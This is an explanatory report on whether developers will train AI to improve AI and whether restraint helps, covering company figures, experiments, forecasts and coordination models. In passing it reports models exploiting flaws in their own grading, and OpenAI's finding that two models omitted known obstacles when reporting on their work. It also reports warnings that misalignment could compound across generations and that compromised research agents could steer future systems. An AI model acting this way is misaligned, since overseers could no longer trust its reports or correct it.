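# Will someone deliberately train an AI to improve AI, and would the developer hold it back?

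## What it means to train an AI to improve AI, and the argument about restraint

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then do that work better than their predecessors did. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers and a small group of researchers. Since 2025, companies that train the most capable models have reported using those models to write their code and run their experiments. This practice has led to an argument about restraint. A developer that sees a danger in AI that builds AI may hold back, but its caution will protect nobody if another developer builds such a system, fails to restrain it and overtakes the first.

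In this report, a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the best existing level. AI research means all the work of making better models, from the first idea to the last test. Compute is the processing power this work uses. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model. Alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend.

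### How developers make a frontier model

Improving AI starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or a more efficient way to do the arithmetic. Engineers turn the ideas into code, and researchers try them on small models first, because small experiments use little compute and show which ideas deserve more. The ideas that work go into the large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the weights until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, with people, programs or other models grading its answers. Finally, staff test the model for skill and for danger, and use the results to develop the next round of ideas.

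AI can take over part of each of these steps, but how much varies widely. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster without failing any correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting program has, and Anthropic warns against treating them as speedups of real training.

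In a large training run, much of the work is keeping the systems running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it isolated the debugging flag responsible. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. In further training, models can write practice material and grade the answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that training a model on its own output works where someone can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but that results degrade elsewhere. It also finds that models that reward themselves end up exploiting flaws in their own grading. Testing has the same weakness. Anthropic uses one Claude to judge whether another's coding sessions succeeded, which is cheap, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model it judges.

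Coming up with ideas remains the hardest step to hand over to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time.

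### A partial loop and a full one

In a partial self-improvement loop, AI does much of the work of building the next AI, while people still set the direction and approve the steps. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, and the successor can do the same.

The word "self" misleads many readers because it suggests a single program rewriting its own code, which neither definition requires. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the word means only that the process feeds back into itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), counts both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the "self" may even be a whole laboratory of AI agents, people, automated tests and machines. The same paper adds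 that each round has to increase the capacity for the next, a condition that company announcements tend to omit. A growing share of AI labour therefore does not by itself show that the process is self-sustaining.

That condition separates a loop from ordinary automation. A program that assigns jobs to chips saves work, but the time saved does not make it better at scheduling. A loop begins when the work produces a system that does the same work better. *ReSI* (2026) reports a finer scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which has three levels. At the first, a system only modifies itself, and at the second, it improves itself within a fixed algorithm. At the third, the only recursive level, each version is better than the last at improving later versions.

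A late November 2026 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes it in a personal capacity, calls the partial loop "weak recursion" and says it is common throughout industrial history. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the material for more railways. According to the post, "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, has never happened. The historical point is sound, but weak recursion is a very wide category. It includes both a software engineer using a text editor and a laboratory whose staff only sign off on what AI has designed. The argument about restraint depends on where a company falls between those two, specifically how much of the work people still do and how quickly one round of improvement follows another.

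Learning during use is also distinct from training an AI to improve AI. A model may get better at its current task by keeping notes, revising a draft answer or adapting to a user over a long session, but this doesn't help build the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* criticizes writers for applying "self-improvement" to this kind of learning as well as to everything up to systems that conduct AI research on their own. Two headlines about "self-improving AI" may therefore describe systems with almost nothing in common.

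### Four test cases

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude's code helps build the next Claude, but the loop is only partial because engineers set the goals and review the results. The 80% figure is a limited guide to speed, because lines of code measure quantity, as Anthropic notes, and human review has become a new bottleneck there. If people still do a fifth of a job at their old pace, the whole job can go at most five times as fast, however quickly the machine does the rest.

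Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a system that looks for better programs by trial and selection. A person supplies the task, a starting program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best candidates go into a database from which the next proposals start. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, by making a core routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

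The gain from this loop is very small. At 1% per generation, halving training time would take about seventy generations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as also being a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. People still pick each problem and define what counts as better. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), systems of this kind make training more efficient but don't change the research process that produces the improvements, and further progress takes more and more human effort. AlphaEvolve is best seen as one component of a partial loop, since it does too little of the work to be one alone.

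*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools while its language model's weights stay fixed. The agent consists of the model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and its way of working. A program keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

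Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the editing, so that the editor never improved, the gains tapered off quickly. This comparison matters most for the definition because it shows that getting better at coding made the agents better at improving themselves. The new tools also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had played no part in the search. With that model, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

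The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, and neither did the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. The recursion was real, but it was confined to the scaffold. It produced no successor model, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that fixed weights plausibly limit what any scaffold can reach, so unlimited improvement would require changing the weights or the architecture. The paper assumes this limit in its model and does not measure it, and it also warns against taking frozen weights as proof that a system will soon level off. Later projects have begun to change the parts that were fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as letting the agent edit its own self-modification procedure, and *SIA* (2026) updates the weights as well as the scaffold.

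In full recursive self-improvement, a model picks the research direction, designs and starts the training run, tests the result and decides that the new model should replace it. The new model can then do the same. Nobody has reported a case. In August 2026, people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

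The definition is unclear in two cases. In the first, a system can do more than its owner lets it do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) uses the phrase to mean a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor. A company might own such a system and still keep people in charge of every step. In the second case, a person approves the work in name only. A manager who signs a training plan she cannot assess is formally involved, but the machine has made the decision. Hyperdimensional also calls for human control in practice as well as on paper. A fair test is whether the person could have found a reason to refuse, and whether refusing would have stopped the run.

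### What "deliberately" adds, and what a developer can hold back

A developer can get part of a loop in which AI improves AI without aiming for one, because customers pay for models that program well, and those models can also write training code. The deliberate part comes later, when someone decides to train a model on research tasks, to use it on the company's own training software, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaEvolve, or to let it work for days without a check. Whether a step is deliberate matters because restraint can only apply to decisions. A ban on "training AI to improve AI" would achieve little if it covered only models built for that purpose, since it would exempt general coding models that could do much of the same work.

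Restraint is a developer's choice not to train a system, not to use it for AI research, or to limit how fast or how independently it does that research. Companies also speak of restraint when they withhold a model from the public, but they can still use that model for AI research themselves.

Restraint in training means that the developer never builds the system, or stops at some level of capability. This is the most thorough form of restraint, because there are no weights for anyone to steal or use later. It also requires the developer to give up the most, since it loses every other use of the model.

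Restraint in use means keeping the model but limiting what it does inside the company. Ord lists several forms: close monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on how much capability may rise per month, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on particular methods. Another form is a fixed waiting period after training, during which the developer may not use the new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company follows any of these restrictions.

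Withholding a model from release protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the developer's own staff can still use it to build better AI. Anthropic's chart of code output per employee marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, but the gain did not depend on customers having the model. Withholding a model can slow a developer by reducing the revenue available for compute, though a company with patient investors can bear that for some time. Meanwhile, the public knows only the older models and underestimates what the company has.

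### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions the argument can be set out exactly.

1. It can be done: a developer can build an AI system that greatly speeds up, or takes over, the making of better AI.
2. Someone will do it.
3. Whoever does it will not hold it back enough.
4. Rivals will overtake those who do hold back.

The conclusion is that one developer's caution does not protect the world.

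The premise that "it can be done" is true of the partial loop but unproven for the full one. Anthropic concedes that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, and describes a future in which the trend stalls because judgement does not come from scaling or because chips and electricity run short. Much of the public debate treats evidence for the partial loop, such as evidence that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, as support for a future in which nobody is in charge. The newsletter Hyperdimensional objects to this step. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported a marked acceleration at Anthropic on "well-specified tasks". Hyperdimensional asks who specifies those tasks, and suspects that human researchers very often do. The objection does not defeat the argument, because the other three premises may hold for a partial loop that is merely fast. But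 anyone using the argument should state which loop they mean and keep to it.

The argument that someone will train an AI to improve AI does not assume that any developer is malicious. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of abstaining, and decided independently, the chance that all ten abstained would be about 35%. Real developers do not decide independently, because they watch one another, depend on the same few chip suppliers and answer to governments. These influences can raise or lower the chance that all abstain.

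The argument does not define how much a developer must hold a system back for it to be "enough". A company may monitor its models and keep people in every meeting and still fall short, since errors can build up from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own small system could amplify misalignment over successive versions if the tests do not capture everything the designers care about. Anthropic has the same worry about the rare misbehaviour of present models, should those models come to build their successors. The premise is therefore more plausible than an accusation of recklessness, because it can come true even if the developer tries hard but misjudges.

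Whether a rival overtakes a cautious developer depends on the developer's lead and on how much faster the unrestrained rival moves. The lead is the time a rival would need, at the usual pace of progress, to reach the developer's present level. If the lead is long and the rival is only slightly faster, the difference in speed may never matter.

The argument also depends less than it seems to on the careful developer being overtaken. If an unrestrained self-improving system is dangerous wherever it runs, the world is unprotected as soon as someone builds one and fails to control it, whoever is ahead. Being overtaken makes things worse because the careful developer loses the position from which it might have set standards, advised governments or built defences. The conclusion is only that one developer's caution does not protect the world. That caution may still delay the first dangerous system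 or give researchers time to learn how to control one.

### From Good's paper to the Anthropic Institute

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, and Good sketched the mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good (1965) gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

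Good was in favour of building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found that later writers usually leave out this condition. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award from a computing society, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening claim should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. The note was not read at the ceremony, and Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant. It contains the core of the present argument, that the danger lies in the rivalry among those who would build the machine as well as in the machine itself.

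Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the idea at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. His colleagues Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly quickly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a general audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credited it with applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. Bostrom asked whether people could set the starting conditions so that they would survive an explosion.

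The Anthropic Institute's statement, which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported on 4 June 2026, uses different evidence from all of these. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it inside a company where AI was doing part of the work of improving AI, and they used that company's own figures. Outsiders cannot check most of those figures, which make a product the company sells look good. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in the statement some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

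### Two opposite lessons

People who accept all four premises still disagree about what to do. Some conclude that we must race, because if someone will build the system regardless, it is better for the most careful developer to build it first. Others conclude that we must coordinate, because if nobody can usefully hold back alone, developers and governments should arrange to hold back together.

People who draw either lesson must make an exception to one of the premises. A developer that races must exempt itself from the claim that whoever builds such a system will not hold it back enough, believing that it will keep control under the same pressure that it expects will make its rivals lose it. Those who want to coordinate must treat "someone will do it" as a prediction of what happens without rules, which an agreement could prevent.

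Anthropic argues for coordination while continuing to build AI. It says that a slowdown would probably be good, but that one that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would only change who is in front. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that all could verify. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

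Hyperdimensional proposes an alternative to both racing and a joint halt. Laws, regulations and norms worldwide would keep AI from controlling the development of its successors, but AI-assisted research would stay legal, partly because the companies' safety work relies on AI to monitor agents and study alignment. In return, the largest companies would accept audits, disclose incidents and let outside evaluators work within their development teams. The proposal addresses the danger of the full loop. It would subject the partial loop to inspection but includes no way to slow it down, even though the same post acknowledges that a partial loop could make capabilities rise faster than ever before over the next year or so.

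## Who is already training AI to improve AI

Developers are already running the partial loop. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, and Google's leaders discuss the subject with investors. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September. Anthropic gave its figures in its June statement and in a September index. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), written for the Associated Press, explains what that index counts. Several remarks by Google's leaders come from *2027*, by the personal blogger therandomarchivist, which gives the date and occasion of each remark but is a weaker source than a company document. RSI is the industry's abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.

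| Developer | Stated position | Its own figures | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has an automated "research intern" (September 2026) and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (mid-August 2026) | Set priorities, judge ideas and results, decide whether to scale, pause or deploy |
| Anthropic | Uses AI to speed up its research but rejects full recursive self-improvement (November 2026) | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) and "led" 26% of AI research (August 2026) | Choose goals and supervise the work |
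| Google | "Starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (October 2026) | AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% (May 2025) | Pick problems and work with the models on the next versions |

Most of these figures count machine hours, lines of code or tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much faster the models themselves are improving.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's two dates come from a livestream in October 2025. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as an AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior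 researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

The August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is equivalent to roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. OpenAI adds up the running time of its agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps, and divides the total into eight-hour days. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. Their use did grow fast, since before June their total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

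OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Some teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team ended its sessions. Very little of the output was high-level planning, even in August.

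Researchers stepped in to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This casts some doubt on whether the agents amount to an intern that can handle tasks of a few days, though an intervention may be only a brief correction, and the figure covers six months, so it includes older models. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. It also cautions that its researchers run more experiments than before partly because they have more compute.

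On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on two new models, Astra and Sol. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. In one test, therandomarchivist reports, Astra rewrote the training process of a small language model and cut the training time by 42.87% on average (a speedup of about 1.75 times), while Sol cut it by 14.59% (about 1.17 times). These were short experiments on an H100, a type of Nvidia chip, so they are weak evidence of how much either model could speed up a frontier training run. OpenAI also found that both models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. This matters because OpenAI's researchers increasingly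 direct experiments through such reports.

### Anthropic's count of who leads

For its index, Anthropic used its own models to classify research tasks by how large a part Claude plays in them. According to Huamani and Ortutay, Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it end to end from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude led fewer than 1% of the company's AI research tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated with the researchers in more than 90% of tasks, according to therandomarchivist, and in August about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform.

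A person set the goal of each of these tasks by writing the prompt, so the 26% does not represent a quarter of the decisions about what Anthropic researches. The figure also depends on how Anthropic divides work into tasks, because many small jobs can outweigh a single decision about the direction of the next model. The rise from under 1% is better evidence than the 26% itself, provided that Anthropic divided and rated the work the same way throughout.

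On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the results. METR examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and concluded in November that people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

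### Google and the developers that report less

Google's leaders have mostly commented on AI improving AI rather than giving measurements. In September 2026 Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On 14 October Sergey Brin, a co-founder, made his remark about the treadmill and said that Google staff were using current models to help build the next ones. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to bring further acceleration over the next twelve months.

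Brin described a partial loop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which fits Pichai's account but does not confirm it, since a company can release models faster for many reasons. The AlphaEvolve figure is still more precise than any of these statements, but it is now a year and a half old.

There is even less public evidence about Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a survey of the field for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that multiple frontier developers report that AI generates most of their new code. But they found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether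 these developers are behind OpenAI and Anthropic or simply publish less. All of them train models that write code, so they could run a partial loop, and it would be surprising if their engineers did not use those models.

### Start-ups and secrecy

Some newer companies have made self-improvement their main business. Schlak reported in Der Spiegel in July 2026 (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*) that some companies believed the breakthrough was near and were raising hundreds of millions in capital. Two start-ups, Ricursive Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, are named after the idea.

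Such companies matter to the argument even if they never catch up with the largest developers. OpenAI could stop using its models for research and still sell them to customers. A start-up whose investors paid for self-improving AI has much less else to sell, so it might have to close if it held that AI back. But hundreds of millions of dollars buy far less compute than the largest developers have, and a start-up that wants to train its own frontier model would soon need more.

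Companies do much of this work out of public view, keeping both models and evidence to themselves. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving* (Perrigo, TIME, 14 October 2026) describes a "secretive race" among companies that warn of self-improving AI while working to build it. METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from three unreleased models, which the company had finished training between July and October. METR also estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public report (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released externally at the High threshold, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that threshold earlier.

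Companies have ordinary commercial reasons not to disclose how AI speeds up their research, since doing so would help competitors do the same. As a result, the public record probably lags behind what the companies can do. The most open companies also attract the most criticism as a result, which gives the others a reason to stay quiet.

### Who else could run a loop

The "someone" in the argument doesn't have to be one of these companies. Whether a state or a small team could do it instead depends on their compute, staff and data, and on which loop is meant.

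Frontier developers have the most of all three. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, predicted that the effective workforce of each American frontier developer would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, almost all of it AI. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents in August roughly match the prediction of tens of thousands, although an agent is not equivalent to an employee. These companies also have records that nobody else has. When Anthropic tested Claude's judgement against its researchers' choices, it took the examples from its own staff's working sessions. Thousands of such sessions, including their dead ends and corrections, could be used to teach a model how to do AI research.

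A small team can afford the agents. The median OpenAI researcher uses $600 of AI a day, which comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, or $1.5 million for a team of ten. Individual projects can cost much less. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

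Agents can also train a model if someone gives them a good starting point. RSI Arena, an October 2026 study that therandomarchivist describes, gave ten frontier AI agents a budget for experiments and a base language model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. All ten turned it into a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median 76% of the gap between the base model and a professionally trained reference version. But the agents did not have to produce the base model, the step that takes thousands of chips for a frontier system.

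A small team can therefore run a partial loop that improves scaffolds, training recipes and modest models. If the team rents a frontier model, the model's owner can monitor the team's use and cut off access. Nobody can do that if the team downloads an open-weight model, but the team is then limited to what the model's developer chose to publish. The team might even run the full loop at a small scale, with a small model that designs and trains a slightly better small model. That would meet the definition of full recursive self-improvement without overtaking anybody. To threaten the leaders, the team's loop would have to find far cheaper ways of training before the leaders' much larger loops did.

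States are harder to classify. A rich state can pay for chips and electricity on the scale of a frontier developer, but it cannot quickly assemble the staff or the research records. If it took control of a developer on its territory, it would get both, along with that developer's loop. A state could also use espionage to interfere with a loop it could not build itself. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI agents doing research inside a company have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence the development of future systems.

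Leading developers, states that control one of them, and small teams can all run a partial loop. A leading developer or a state that controls one could plausibly be the first to run the full loop at the frontier. It is much less plausible that a small team could do so on its own.

### An aim for some, disavowed by others

The developers agree on the partial loop but not on the full one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent it, although he considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that he thinks today's models cannot yet build their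 successors alone but may be able to in the near future.

OpenAI wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and it calls progress toward "aligned RSI" (recursive self-improvement) important for its mission. But it says that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. One of those benefits, OpenAI says, is that an automated researcher could also work on safety. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace with other capabilities.

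Critics do not accept the distinction as Anthropic draws it. Twelve days before Amodei's essay, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of pursuing what he disavows. Anthropic's own researchers have invited this accusation by using the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already "a present phenomenon", by which he meant the partial loop.

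The disavowal matters because a company that keeps people in charge of the direction and the approvals can still stop. But every model that leads a larger share of the tasks brings the full loop closer, whatever its developer intends. A developer that has automated every step except the final approval could close the loop by no longer requiring that approval. Anthropic and a competitor that wants the full loop may therefore do nearly the same work for years and differ only at the end, when the pressure to continue is likely to be greatest.

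### Forecasts of the full loop

In May 2026 Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028. He moved his best guess from 2028 to 2027 on 12 October, according to therandomarchivist, partly because of TasteVal, which tests whether models can tell which experiments are worth running. Performance on one measure, based on the compute that experiments use, had recently doubled about every three months. Performance on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result at a fixed budget, took an estimated 14.6 months to double. Between Clark's revision and the end of 2027, performance would double almost five times at the first rate but only once at the second, so how likely 2027 looks depends heavily on the measure.

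The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update on 10 November in which all six of its researchers expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means a system that can fully automate coding and match the research judgement of the best human AI researchers. One of the group's extrapolations gave a 65% chance by the end of 2027, with July as the median date. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, had previously expected it around 2030. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. A superhuman AI researcher could run the full loop, but its owner might still keep people in charge, so these dates are the earliest for the loop itself.

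These forecasts are less independent than they appear. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's revision. The report covers only one company and relies partly on evidence that isn't public. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several forecasters will have made the same mistake.

Many AI researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic's June statement left some experts unpersuaded. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop, records disagreement among specialists about how far AI research could be automated. OpenAI's data offer the sceptics some support, because its agents contribute least to choosing what to research. If that step can't be automated, developers could automate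 nearly everything else and AI still couldn't improve itself without people.

Recent progress has been faster than some forecasters expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and already expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that followed. But as of October 2026, Sarma and colleagues knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. A full loop by the end of 2027 is likely enough that developers and governments should plan for it, but the evidence does not yet show that it is the most probable outcome.

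## Whether someone always builds what can be built

Developers have already built the partial loop, but the full loop is still a forecast. People who expect it often rely on a general belief that somebody will build any technology that is possible. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against this belief and quotes a careful version of it from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He set no date, so his conjecture allows for a technology that arrives forty years late as well as one that arrives next year. That difference matters greatly to anyone deciding about self-improving AI now.

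### The chance that everyone holds back

Suppose five developers can run a full loop and each has an 80% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At least one therefore goes ahead in about two cases out of three, even though each developer will probably hold back. If each has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do rises to about 77%. For that chance to reach 90%, each developer would need about a 98% chance of holding back.

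These figures cover a single decision. If the five developers each have a 95% chance of holding back and face the choice afresh every year, the chance that all of them hold back for three years is about 46%.

The result changes if the developers respond to the same evidence, laws or public pressure. In each row of the following table, every developer still has an 80% chance of holding back, and only the connection between their choices differs.

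| How the five choices are connected | Chance that all five hold back |
|---|---|
| All five respond to the same law or evidence and always choose alike | 0.80 |
| A clear shared warning has even odds of appearing; each developer holds back with probability 0.98 if it does and 0.62 if it doesn't | 0.50 |
| They choose independently | 0.33 |
| Exactly one always breaks ranks, and each is equally likely to be the one | 0 |

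The last row is extreme, but something like it could happen if four developers holding back made it more profitable for the fifth to go ahead. A law that applied to all five, or a frightening public accident, would move the group towards the top of the table. Correlation also makes it more likely that all five go ahead together. In the top row this happens in the remaining 20% of cases, perhaps because they all trusted the same faulty safety test. If they chose independently, it would happen in about one case in 3,000.

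### The unilateralist's curse

A group can act too often even if every member means well, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can start a project alone. Each agent estimates the project's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the project needs only the most optimistic agent's approval to start. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

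In the model, a project's true value is V* and each agent's estimate of it is V* + d, where d is an independent random error. F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. An agent therefore mistakes a harmful project for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the project does one unit of harm (V* = −1), a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

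The curse also works in reverse. If a joint halt needs every developer's consent, the developer that most doubts the danger can block it.

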